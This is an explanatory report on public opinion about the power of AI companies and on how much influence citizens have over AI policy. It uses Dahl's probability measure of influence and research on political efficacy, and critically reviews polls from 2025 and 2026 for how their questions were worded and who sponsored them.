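# Public Opinion on the Power of AI Companies, and How Much Influence Citizens Have over AI Policy

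## What influence over AI policy means and how it can be measured

AI policy is the set of laws, regulations, permits and company decisions that determine who may build artificial intelligence, how they may sell it and what people may do with it. Large majorities in recent polls say that AI companies and their leaders have too much power, and many people feel they have little control over the technology. That feeling is about perceived influence, which is how much effect people believe they, or citizens in general, have on policy. Actual influence is the difference that citizens' actions or opinions make to policy, compared with what would have happened without them. Pollsters can ask people about perceived influence directly, but actual influence is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and most research on it comes from policy areas older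 than AI.

### Who decides, and how citizens reach them

The US Congress can set national rules on AI. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Citizens can vote for or against members, write to or call them, donate to their campaigns or join an organisation that lobbies them. Most bills die without a vote, so persuading a committee chair to schedule a vote can matter as much as persuading members to vote a particular way.

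The president and federal agencies act faster than legislatures. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to The Next Web (2026), set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "burdensome" state laws and tied some federal broadband money to states' restraint in regulating AI. No legislature voted on these measures. Citizens can influence agencies mainly through public comments on proposed rules, lawsuits and the elected officials who oversee the agencies.

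The order was part of a long dispute over preemption, which is when a national law overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. Earlier in 2025, Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Legislators in more than 40 states introduced about 250 bills in 2025 on government use of AI alone, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

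In 23 states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed (Matsusaka 2025, *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*). The federal government offers no such route. California gives petitioners 90 days and required 546,651 signatures as of 2024, which few groups can collect without money or a large membership. Californians can also write and adopt laws themselves by ballot initiative, as they did with a privacy law in 2020. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* (Tech Policy Press) dates the technology industry's complaints about a "patchwork" of state rules to that vote.

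Local councils and planning boards decide whether a company may build a data centre, a warehouse of computers that run AI, on a particular site. Residents can usually speak at the meetings, and a few dozen people can fill the room. A refusal stops or moves one building but does not change national rules or the design of the AI system.

The companies themselves make many of the most important decisions, such as which models to train, when to release them and which requests they should refuse. Citizens don't elect the companies' executives, but can influence them as customers, employees, shareholders or plaintiffs, or indirectly through any of the public bodies above.

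People who can contact a decision maker may still not get a regular hearing. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj et al., 2025) reports questionnaire responses from twelve decision makers in government, business, universities and civil society. Many were fairly easy to contact, but few dealt regularly with interest groups outside their own institution. One senator did rely on such groups, and described asking each one who disagreed with it and discounting any that left out a major objection. Twelve people are too few to represent the whole field, but the senator's practice suggests that an organisation able to brief a legislator honestly can offer something a form letter does not.

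### Three meanings of concentrated power

Concentration of power means that a few companies, people or governments hold most of the control over AI, its profits and the rules that govern it. People who worry about it may have any of these three kinds of control in mind.

Market power is the ability to set prices and terms, or to keep rivals out, because customers have few alternatives. Political power is the ability to change what governments do, for instance by lobbying or paying for campaigns. Control over the technology is the ability to decide what an AI system can do and who may use it. These often go together, but a company can have one without much of another. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives up much of its control over the technology because anyone can then run and alter the model, but it may still sell a great deal of that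 technology. A small firm with little market power can have political influence through a trade association that writes amendments. The remedies also differ. Breaking up a dominant company, for example, would not by itself limit what its successors spend on elections.

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl separated the base of an actor's power (money, office, popularity) from the means of using it, the range of decisions it affects and the size of the effect. An actor may have a base of power without using it, so an AI company's revenue is evidence of what the company could do in politics, but only weak evidence of what it has done. Dahl also criticised a study of a Southern city that had asked local leaders to pick the ten people they would want to decide a major project, and had inferred from the answers that a small elite ran the city. The question did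 not distinguish between taxes, schools and new industry, so the answers could not show whether the same people prevailed on all of them. A poll that asks whether AI companies have "too much power" has the same weakness, because a respondent may be thinking of prices, elections or a chatbot's answers.

### Influence as a difference in probability

Dahl's measure of the size of an effect is simple enough to write in one line:

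influence = (probability of the outcome if the actor acts) − (probability of the outcome if the actor does not)

In one of Dahl's examples, a president appeals on television for higher taxes. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the appeal and a 0.1 chance without it, the appeal's influence is the difference, 0.3. In another example, a bill on federal aid to schools has a 0.6 chance of winning over two thirds of the Democratic senators. Dahl reckoned that the chance would stay at virtually 0.6 whatever he did as a private citizen, but that the majority leader's full support might raise it to 0.8.

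A hypothetical example shows how much the influence of one citizen and an organised group can differ. A state bill would require AI companies to undergo safety audits, and one senator is undecided. The bill has a 0.30 chance of passing if the senator remains doubtful and a 0.50 chance if the senator is persuaded, which will happen only if at least 500 constituents write in. Without an organised campaign, there is a 0.10 chance that this many will write. The bill's overall chance of passing is then 0.30 + (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.32.

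Now one more person considers writing. The extra letter changes the senator's mind only if exactly 499 other people write, and the chance of that is, say, 1 in 1,000. The letter's influence is 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. An organisation that can guarantee 600 letters raises the bill's chance of passing to 0.50, so its influence is 0.18, or 900 times as large.

| Who acts (all figures invented) | Chance of passing with the action | Chance without it | Influence |
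|---|---|---|---|
| One person writing alone | 0.3202 | 0.3200 | 0.0002 |
| An organisation whose 600 members all write | 0.5000 | 0.3200 | 0.1800 |
| One of those 600 members, given that the other 599 write | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0 |

The last row shows that individual figures need not add up to the group's figure. Any one member could have not written without changing anything, because 599 others wrote, yet the 600 letters together had a large effect on the bill. A member who says "my letter makes no difference" may be right, but would be wrong to conclude that the campaign makes none. Whoever recruited the 600 has an influence close to the full 0.18 if nobody else in the district would have done it.

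Real senators have no exact threshold, and one letter with new information may influence them more than a hundred copies of a template. If the companies respond with their own campaign, the "with the action" figure should include its effect, which may cancel the gain. Influence can also be negative. In Dahl's example, a father's request that his son mow the lawn causes the son to go swimming. A protest that turns voters against its own cause would be a political equivalent.

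In the invented case, the organisation has a large influence and still loses half the time. A single victory or defeat therefore does not prove whether citizens had influence.

### Influence, congruence and responsiveness

Researchers can't observe how a vote would have gone without citizens' influence, so they often compare policy with public opinion instead. They do this in two ways, neither of which measures influence directly.

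Congruence is a match between policy and what most people want, whatever caused it. Responsiveness is policy changing because public opinion changed. Researchers usually estimate responsiveness as a slope, such as how much more likely a legislator is to vote for a bill when more constituents favour it. Matsusaka gives an example of how the two can conflict. Suppose the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, but later come to want $11. A perfectly responsive government raises the wage by the same dollar, to $12, which is more than citizens want, while a government that ignores the shift keeps it at the $11 they now want.

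The conflict also appears in real data. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) studied 39 state policies and found that they were highly responsive to public opinion but matched what the majority wanted only half the time.

Congruence can also occur without influence. Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 senators by how often the Senate's decisions matched their votes. A senator who correctly guessed which side would win each vote, and joined it, would have ranked first without influencing anyone. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. *Measuring Political Inequality* (Bartels, 2023) reviews research in which some groups likewise get much of what they want without having caused it, which political scientists sometimes call "democracy by coincidence". Politicians may share the group's views, or a common cause may move both sides, as when a foreign threat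 makes voters and ministers favour more defence spending. Policy can also shape opinion, since people grow used to the laws they live under.

The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws, for example, was congruent with public opinion if most voters opposed the ban. But one cannot tell from the tally alone whether senators were responding to constituents or state officials, or following their own convictions.

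Influence through action also differs from responsiveness in which policy changes it covers. It excludes changes that politicians make after reading polls if no citizen has acted, but includes those that a small, well-organised group brings about even when most people have no opinion on the policy.

### What people believe about their influence

Political scientists have studied perceived influence since the 1950s under the name political efficacy. Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller introduced the term in *The Voter Decides* (1954), which drew on election surveys at the University of Michigan. According to Arzheimer's *Political Efficacy* (2008), the Michigan group chose its survey statements before developing the theory, picking ones that seemed interesting at the time, and asked people whether they agreed. One statement was "People like me don't have any say about what the government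 does," and another was about whether politics seemed too complicated to follow.

Those two statements are about different things, as Robert Lane pointed out in 1959. A person can understand politics well and still think that officials never listen. In 1974 George Balch showed statistically that the answers fell into two groups: external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like oneself, and internal efficacy, the belief that one understands politics well enough to take part. *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study* (Niemi, Craig and Mattei, 1991) later tested four new questions on internal efficacy and found that they measured a single attitude, distinct from external efficacy and from trust.

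Researchers still disagree about what some survey statements measure. Arzheimer classes the old statement that voting is the only way to have a say under internal efficacy, while Saris and Torcal (2009), in *Alternative measurement procedures and models for Political Efficacy*, treat it as a belief about the political system. They also found that direct questions measured efficacy much better than asking people to agree or disagree with statements, which is a reason to be cautious about polls that use the older format.

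Trust is also distinct from external efficacy. *New Measures of Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust* (Shingles, 1987) follows the sociologist William Gamson in describing trust as the expectation that government will produce good results whether or not citizens take part. People who distrust AI regulators but think pressure works therefore have good reason to write to them, while people who trust regulators to handle AI may see no need to.

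The standard questions on external efficacy are about government. A question about control over AI in general also covers companies, so a low score on it is not quite the same as low external efficacy.

People can overestimate or underestimate their political influence. In the invented case, a lone letter writer who expects to swing the bill greatly overestimates it, while a member of the 600 who thinks the whole campaign is hopeless underestimates it just as much. People may also misjudge their chances because they are wrong about how many others agree with them, an error known as pluralistic ignorance. But a feeling of powerlessness can be accurate. Campbell and colleagues assumed from the start that richer and better-educated people considered themselves more influential because they were. Researchers usually can't measure the gap between perceived and actual influence exactly, since "somewhat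 agree" is not a probability. At best, they can tell whether people overestimate or underestimate their influence.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Polls record what people believe and want at a given moment, including how much influence they think they have. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that the answers depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. Bartels notes, for example, that Americans are much more hostile to spending on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor". A survey experiment, in which researchers show randomly chosen respondents different texts or images, can identify what changes an answer, but not whether the changed answer ever affects a law. Of the 251 studies reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), nearly 60% used surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. As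 a result, much more is known about attitudes to AI than about the effects of those attitudes.

Field experiments come closest to Dahl's formula. Researchers randomly assign a treatment in a real-life setting. For example, they might arrange phone calls to some randomly chosen lawmakers but not others, then compare the two groups to estimate the calls' effect. The method suits small, repeatable tactics but not mass movements or a decade of lobbying, which researchers can't assign at random.

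Natural experiments use chance variation that the researchers did not create. Rain on the day of a protest keeps some people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, which lets researchers compare places with large and small crowds. The comparison fails if the rain also affected the outcome in another way, for example by keeping voters from the polls. Suitable natural experiments are also rare.

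Case studies trace who asked for what in a single decision, when they asked, and how officials reacted. They can establish that a demand came before the concession and that the two sides were in contact, both of which Dahl considered necessary for a claim of power. However, they cannot show what would have happened if nobody had protested, and historians study famous victories more often than little-known failures.

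Cross-national datasets record many campaigns or countries using the same coding rules, so researchers can examine which features tend to accompany success. But campaigners choose tactics to suit their circumstances, so a method may look effective because people used it where they were already likely to win. The best-known datasets on protest campaigns cover attempts to remove a government or end an occupation, which are much larger aims than securing a rule on testing AI models.

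## Polls on the power of AI companies and their leaders

Polls in 2025 and 2026 asked people whether they like AI companies, whether the companies have too much political influence, who gains from the technology and whether governments should regulate it. People's answers to these questions need not align. Someone can dislike Meta, think oil companies have more influence in Washington, expect AI to make the rich richer and still oppose new rules for it. Several of the organisations that paid for the polls also campaign on the subject, so the wording of the questions matters as much as the percentages.

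### Dislike of the companies and their executives

In a July 2026 survey of competitive congressional districts, 23% of respondents viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably, including 35% very unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project that also advises campaigners on their messages. Voters in competitive districts may differ from voters nationwide.

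AI is more popular than the companies that develop it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports that 46% of respondents to a national survey on 1–5 October viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports another October poll, in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society but 50% called it good for them personally.

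These views can change quickly. In September, Navigator had found that 42% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. Among Republicans, the favourable share rose from 47% in September to 54% in October. The October survey began two days after President Trump met AI executives at the White House. The meeting may have caused the rise, but part of it could be chance because samples of one party are small. For example, in a September poll by AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, the margin of error for the 669 Republicans was 4.7 percentage points.

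Most people have no opinion of the heads of some leading AI companies. In Navigator's October survey, 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman of OpenAI and 83% with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More people viewed each man unfavourably than favourably (22% to 13% for Altman, 12% to 6% for Amodei). Far more people could rate Elon Musk (36% favourable, 56% unfavourable) and Mark Zuckerberg (27% favourable, 53% unfavourable), who were famous for cars and social media long before they were famous for AI. Respondents who judge "AI leaders" as a group are probably thinking of Musk and Zuckerberg.

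Navigator's July survey also tested a much harsher statement, that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics at everyone else's expense. Respondents preferred it to a more positive view by 65% to 22%. Offering an alternative helps, because people tend to agree with any single statement a pollster reads to them. But the harsh statement combines claims about corruption, addiction, political manipulation and greed, and a respondent who believes only one of them will probably still pick it if the positive view seems too kind. The result is therefore only weak evidence that two thirds of people in those districts think the executives are corrupt, though it is good evidence that about that many prefer a hostile description of them to a friendly one, which is close to what the favourability question had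 already shown.

### Too much power, and over what

Seven in ten Americans told YouGov in July 2026 that Big Tech companies and their chief executives have too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*. The Little Tech Association, which sponsored the poll, represents about 200 smaller technology companies, and its largest funders include Y Combinator, Proton, Replit and Yelp. Its members could benefit from limits on their biggest rivals.

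The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the largest technology companies, paid for a Morning Consult survey and published it in *Majority of Americans Question Trump’s Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026). Two news organisations with less obvious stakes in the answer have asked related questions: Napolitan News Service in *Strong Majority Says AI Gives More Power To Tech Companies Than Users* (2025) and Fox News in *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*.

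| Sponsor and pollster | Dates and sample | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Tech Association, YouGov | 6–13 July 2026, 1,275 adults | Do Big Tech companies and their CEOs have too much power or too little? | 71% too much, 2% too little |
| Tech Oversight Project, Morning Consult | 17–19 December 2025, 1,800 registered voters | Does Big Tech have too much influence in Washington? | 61% too much |
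| Napolitan News Service, RMG Research | 23–24 July 2025, 1,000 registered voters | Does AI give more power to the companies that create it or to its users? | 59% companies |
| Fox News, Beacon Research and Shaw & Company | 12–15 June 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Which is the greater threat to the country's future, big tech or big government? | 52% big tech, 47% big government |
| Navigator Research | April 2026, national survey | Which industries have too much influence over US politics? (Pick up to three.) | 34% tech and AI, 40% oil and gas |

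The figure at the bottom of the table is less than half the one at the top, probably largely because the questions had different formats. YouGov's respondents could say "too much" about technology companies without comparing them with other industries, and many might have said the same of banks or drug companies. Navigator's respondents had to choose from a list, so someone who thought every industry on it had too much influence could still name three others and leave technology out. The 34% who chose tech and AI companies therefore consider them among the worst offenders, and the share who think they have too much influence is almost certainly higher. Navigator's results do show that people don't single out AI companies. Oil and gas also came first when Navigator asked about influence over Trump, with 35% against 23% for tech and AI.

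The questions also concern different kinds of power. Napolitan asked about the balance between a company and its users, which has little to do with lobbying, while Morning Consult asked about power in Washington. YouGov did not define "power" and asked about companies and chief executives together, so a respondent who objected only to Musk could not say so separately. "Big Tech" is also a loose label. The Tech Oversight Project's examples were Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, so a parent worried about Instagram could answer "too much influence" without thinking of AI.

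Of these sponsors, only Fox News has published a comparison over several years. In 2019, 58% of voters named big government as the greater threat and 35% named big tech. Trump was president during both polls, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the reversal. Big tech's current five-point lead is less certain, because with about 1,000 respondents the margin of error on the gap between two answers is roughly six points. Very conservative voters still named government as the greater threat, by 11 points, while Republicans as a whole were split.

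Sponsors can also overstate sound results. The Tech Oversight Project's press release says that an "overwhelming majority" worry about Trump's closeness to Big Tech, but the figure was 54%, with 26% disagreeing. It also says that 49% believe Trump is "doing Big Tech's bidding" on AI. According to the release's own list of findings, 49% said that Big Tech benefits most when the administration makes AI policy, but a company can benefit from a decision it did nothing to bring about. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* repeated a similar claim, that 49% thought Trump was carrying out a pro-Big Tech agenda.

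### Who people expect to gain from AI

The clearest poll question on who would benefit most from advances in AI comes from Britain. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports that YouGov put it to 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Of those surveyed, 68% chose the wealthiest households and corporations, 10% chose working people and the middle class, and 22% weren't sure. Stone runs Diffusion, which published the study with philanthropic money, and writes that no funder influenced what the study examined or found.

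The question had no option for "everyone about equally", which would probably have drawn some people away from the first answer. When Britons were asked why wealthy people in Britain had succeeded, 62% said the wealthy had been given more opportunities and 27% said they had worked harder. Some of the 68% may therefore be applying to AI what they already believed about the economy.

In the ABC News poll, 54% of US respondents said there was a high risk of AI increasing economic inequality. Answers were similar across income groups, but 66% of Democrats saw a high risk, compared with 36% of Republicans. Half of the same sample said AI was good for them personally, which may be because people can expect to gain something themselves even if they expect the rich to gain most.

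### Rules for AI and who should write them

Diffusion's survey also asked people which of two statements they agreed with more. One began "We need strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure" and added that voluntary guidelines were not enough. The other said that companies should be trusted to innovate responsibly and that government shouldn't stand in the way with more rules. 85% of people chose the first, and 10% the second. Someone who wanted modest rules for a few dangerous uses would probably have chosen the first too, because the alternative was no new rules.

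A tracking survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that support for regulation grew from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25. Stone cites this rise, along with Diffusion's 85% and a separate 89% for putting safety before speed, to argue that support has grown for years and that the 85% therefore can't be an effect of wording. The tracking survey supports the claim that most Britons want regulation, but the other two figures came from different questions, so they don't show that support has climbed to 85%.

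Wording matters even more when a question criticizes the people it asks about. According to *UK AI Compass*, the website for Diffusion's study, 63.5% of Britons want to rein in "the unchecked power of the US tech billionaires" behind AI. That includes 90% of Green voters, 73% of Labour voters, 55% of Reform voters and 47% of Conservatives. The phrase presents the power as unchecked, foreign and held by billionaires. Stone treats it as a campaign frame, tested against a pro-business alternative. The result is useful evidence that the slogan appeals to voters at both ends of British politics, but it provides little evidence of which laws they would accept.

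A similar problem affects a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered US voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Few people in a democracy will say that billionaires should decide instead of the public. It is harder to say which public body should decide and what trade-offs to accept.

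Some sponsored questions were fairer. In a poll for the Tech Oversight Project, Morning Consult asked voters about preemption and gave a reason for each side. Voters could choose to let states make their own AI rules to meet local needs, or to have Congress stop them so that companies wouldn't face a patchwork of state rules. They preferred state rules by 57% to 24%, and 18% weren't sure.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to find out which policies people would choose when they had to weigh several features at once. Each respondent compared proposed regulations in which the researchers randomly varied three features: whether the purpose was to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally.

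One proposal might have the government write national rules that prioritize safety, while the other has technology firms write international rules that prioritize innovation. A respondent who picks the first might do so because of any of these three features, so one choice isn't enough to tell which feature mattered. But over thousands of random pairings, government proposals include safety as often as innovation, and national rules as often as international ones. If people still choose government proposals more often than company proposals, the reason must be that the government would write the rules.

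The survey firm Dynata ran the experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Government had an advantage of only about 3 points over technology firms.

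Those figures understate the preferences somewhat, because the two proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs and the same rule-writer in about 43%, so that feature couldn't affect the choice. Dividing each figure by the remaining 57% gives the advantage when the proposals differed, which was about 21 points for safety (a split of roughly 60 to 40) and about 5 points for government (roughly 53 to 47). Most people in the experiment had a clear preference about what the rules should achieve and a much weaker one about who should write them.

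| Country | Who should develop the rules? |
|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Germany, China | Government |
| India, South Africa | No significant preference |
| Brazil | Technology firms, slightly |

The preference for government also disappeared for rules about AI in the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that firms are the main operators of workplace AI. For Brazil and South Africa, they cite earlier research in which publics favoured non-state alternatives where states were less able to govern complex technologies.

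Support for regulation in general was significantly associated with seeing AI as risky, but not with trust in technology firms, trust in government or left-right ideology. This is a good reason not to treat polls on distrust of AI companies as a measure of support for regulation, or polls on regulation as a measure of distrust.

The experiment did not let respondents choose an independent regulator or rules that a government writes with companies' advice. It also gave no cost or party label for any proposal. Real bills have both, and support often falls once opponents start to talk about them.

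### Trust in governments and parties

People who distrust AI companies do not generally trust government to control them. In the Little Tech Association's poll, fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to manage AI development, but nearly half trusted none of the listed institutions, which included Congress, the Trump administration, state and local officials and small businesses.

British opinion is similar. When asked how much they trusted the UK government "to be able to control AI", 48% of respondents said not at all, 31% said not too much, and 18% expressed some trust. The question combines trust in the government's intentions with confidence in its ability, so someone who thinks ministers are honest but that no country can control AI alone would also answer "not at all".

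AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The Associated Press and NORC paid for the poll themselves. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that 31% approved of Trump's handling of the issue and 67% disapproved.

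Other polls differ on which party leads. Navigator's October survey gave Democrats 32% and "Trump and Republicans" 23%. Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. Siena polled voters instead of all adults, and Navigator put Trump's name in the Republican option, which may have lowered the party's share. The polls are more consistent on the size of the uncommitted group. In Navigator's survey, 44% trusted neither side or weren't sure on AI, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

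People can reasonably want laws from a government they distrust, because a law with fixed duties and penalties depends less on officials' goodwill than a private understanding between ministers and companies. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, even though few approved of how the president was handling AI.

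### Party, age and the people who see benefits

Democrats and Republicans in the US differ more about the dangers of AI than about what the government should prioritise. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritise human control and protecting workers. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm. In the ABC News poll, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society, while 63% of Democrats called it bad.

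Age differences in attitudes to AI depend on the question. In an ABC News poll, 65% of Americans under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But in Britain, 26% of people under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 19% of all adults. Fox News found that positive descriptions of AI had grown especially fast since 2023 among voters under 30, while most voters aged 65 and over still felt afraid or concerned, or disliked it. Young people use AI a lot and also worry about it, so their answers to a single question can be misleading.

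Many people see benefits in AI. In Navigator's October survey, 68% found it appealing that AI could help them find information quickly, and 67% said the same of medical advances. Britons expected AI to do more good than harm for innovation, productivity at work and health care. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted government to make technological innovation a high priority, and slightly fewer wanted the same for competing with China. People with those priorities may see large AI companies as an asset, because training the most advanced models takes a lot of money and computing power.

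Some people who like using AI still think Big Tech has too much power. In the Little Tech Association's poll, 72% of adults had used AI in the previous three months, and more than three in five of those users reported a positive experience, or at least 43% of all adults. Since 71% of all adults thought Big Tech had too much power, at least 14% of adults must be in both groups, and the true share is probably much larger.

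### How much AI matters to voters

Large majorities have less effect on politicians when the issue has low salience, meaning that people care little about it compared with other issues, especially when they vote. AI ranked last of the 13 issues in the poll for Bores's organisation. This result is more credible because the organisation wants politicians to act on AI and would have preferred a high ranking.

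Polls before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 found that the economy was among voters' top concerns. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. The economy, health care and the war with Iran were the top priorities in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). An AP-NORC survey put living costs and the economy well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026).

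A legislator who votes against AI safety rules that 80% of constituents favour may lose very few votes if those constituents choose their candidate based on grocery prices. AI companies, however, care a great deal about how the legislator votes on those rules.

Stone objects to treating AI as a separate issue, because people encounter it through hiring software, prices and hospital appointments. In the UK survey, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a voter who ranks jobs first and AI last may still be worried about AI. This is a fair criticism of issue lists, but worries about jobs help campaigners only if voters connect them to a particular AI policy. A candidate could also respond to those worries with tax cuts or training schemes and leave AI companies alone.

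Data centres are the best evidence that an AI issue can matter in elections. They were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Big majorities opposed having one built in their community, as had 67% of voters in the Fox News poll in June. Data centres are much easier to vote about than the power of AI companies in general, because each has a specific site and a planning application.

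It is harder to tell how many votes the issue changed. In the Ohio Senate race, voters who opposed local data centres backed the winning Democrat, Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News exit polls (2026). But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres, so many of those voters would have supported Brown anyway. Nationally, most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

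## Polls on whether people feel they have a say, and what they think others want

People who think AI companies have too much power may or may not believe that citizens can do something about it. Pollsters have asked about related attitudes, such as control over AI in daily life, confidence in regulators and expectations about the future, but these differ from believing that government listens. What people think others want also matters, because someone who wrongly believes they are outnumbered has less reason to write to a legislator or attend a meeting.

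### Control over AI in one's own life

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,023 US adults how much control they had over the use of AI in their own lives. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports that 57% felt they had little or no control, 30% some, and 13% a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61%. Much of this increase probably came from people who had been unsure, since the share who weren't sure fell from 26% to 21%, while the share who were comfortable with the control they had fell only from 19% to 17%.

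Pew's question is about personal control, which is different from political efficacy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) opens with some Formula 1 drivers' complaints about AI's role in how their engines deploy power at critical moments. A driver who can't override the software lacks control in Pew's sense, but may still have some political influence, because drivers can press the sport's governing body to change the rules. Conversely, a person who has switched off every AI feature on their phone may still feel that no politician would listen to them about AI.

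People who want more personal control don't necessarily want new laws. In the same survey, 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, and an off switch might satisfy many of them. Other kinds of control are harder to get without regulation, because people can't opt out of AI-made content they don't recognise. Although 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

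Pew surveyed another 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) includes no new figure on personal control from that survey, but it does repeat a question about regulation. In the new survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. The figure rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, so many respondents were probably judging the administration. The question also measures confidence in regulators, which is not the same as external efficacy.

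General worry about AI has changed less. In June 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) again reports a figure of about half, although concern among young adults was rising.

### Questions about having a say in policy

A pollster could measure external efficacy on AI by adding two words to the old Michigan statement: "People like me don't have any say about what the government does about AI." Research on attitudes to AI has concentrated on other subjects. Biały and colleagues sorted the 251 studies they reviewed into topics such as health care, security and driverless cars. People's sense of influence over policy was not one of the topics, though some of the 17 studies listed under ethics and governance may have asked about it. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per study on average.

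The word "influence" can also be misleading in a survey. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, asks about people's ability to "recognize and influence AI", but these questions are about the films, songs and articles that apps such as Netflix and Spotify show them. Someone who knows how to change their recommendations would score well even if they had no effect on the law.

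Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) includes several questions that come closer to measuring whether people feel they have a say. The polling firm prepared it for the climate coalition America Is All In. The campaign group Climate Power published it. In one question, 69% agreed and 17% disagreed that decisions about AI should not be left to a small group of private technology companies. This shows that most people want someone besides those companies involved, but it doesn't show that they expect to be involved themselves.

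In another question, 64% chose the statement that America is "rigged for the elite" over one that things are mostly fair. The "rigged" statement was about who gets ahead economically, so it is only loosely related to whether officials listen. Kamala Harris voters were also much more likely to choose it (88%) than Trump voters (41%). If losing an election makes people feel that the system is rigged, the figure could be very different under another president.

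Blue Rose also tested eleven concerns about data centres by showing people random pairs and asking which worried them more. The concern that data centres "are often approved without meaningful input from local residents" won 58% of its match-ups, behind higher utility bills, which came first with 64%, but ahead of land use (52%) and air pollution (51%). These percentages show how people ranked the concerns, not how many Americans feel excluded, because a concern can win by being only slightly more worrying than a weak alternative.

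### Expecting weak safeguards while wanting strong ones

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 75% thought developers would build "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, while 15% thought something would prevent it. Half of all respondents expected it to arrive with minimal safeguards.

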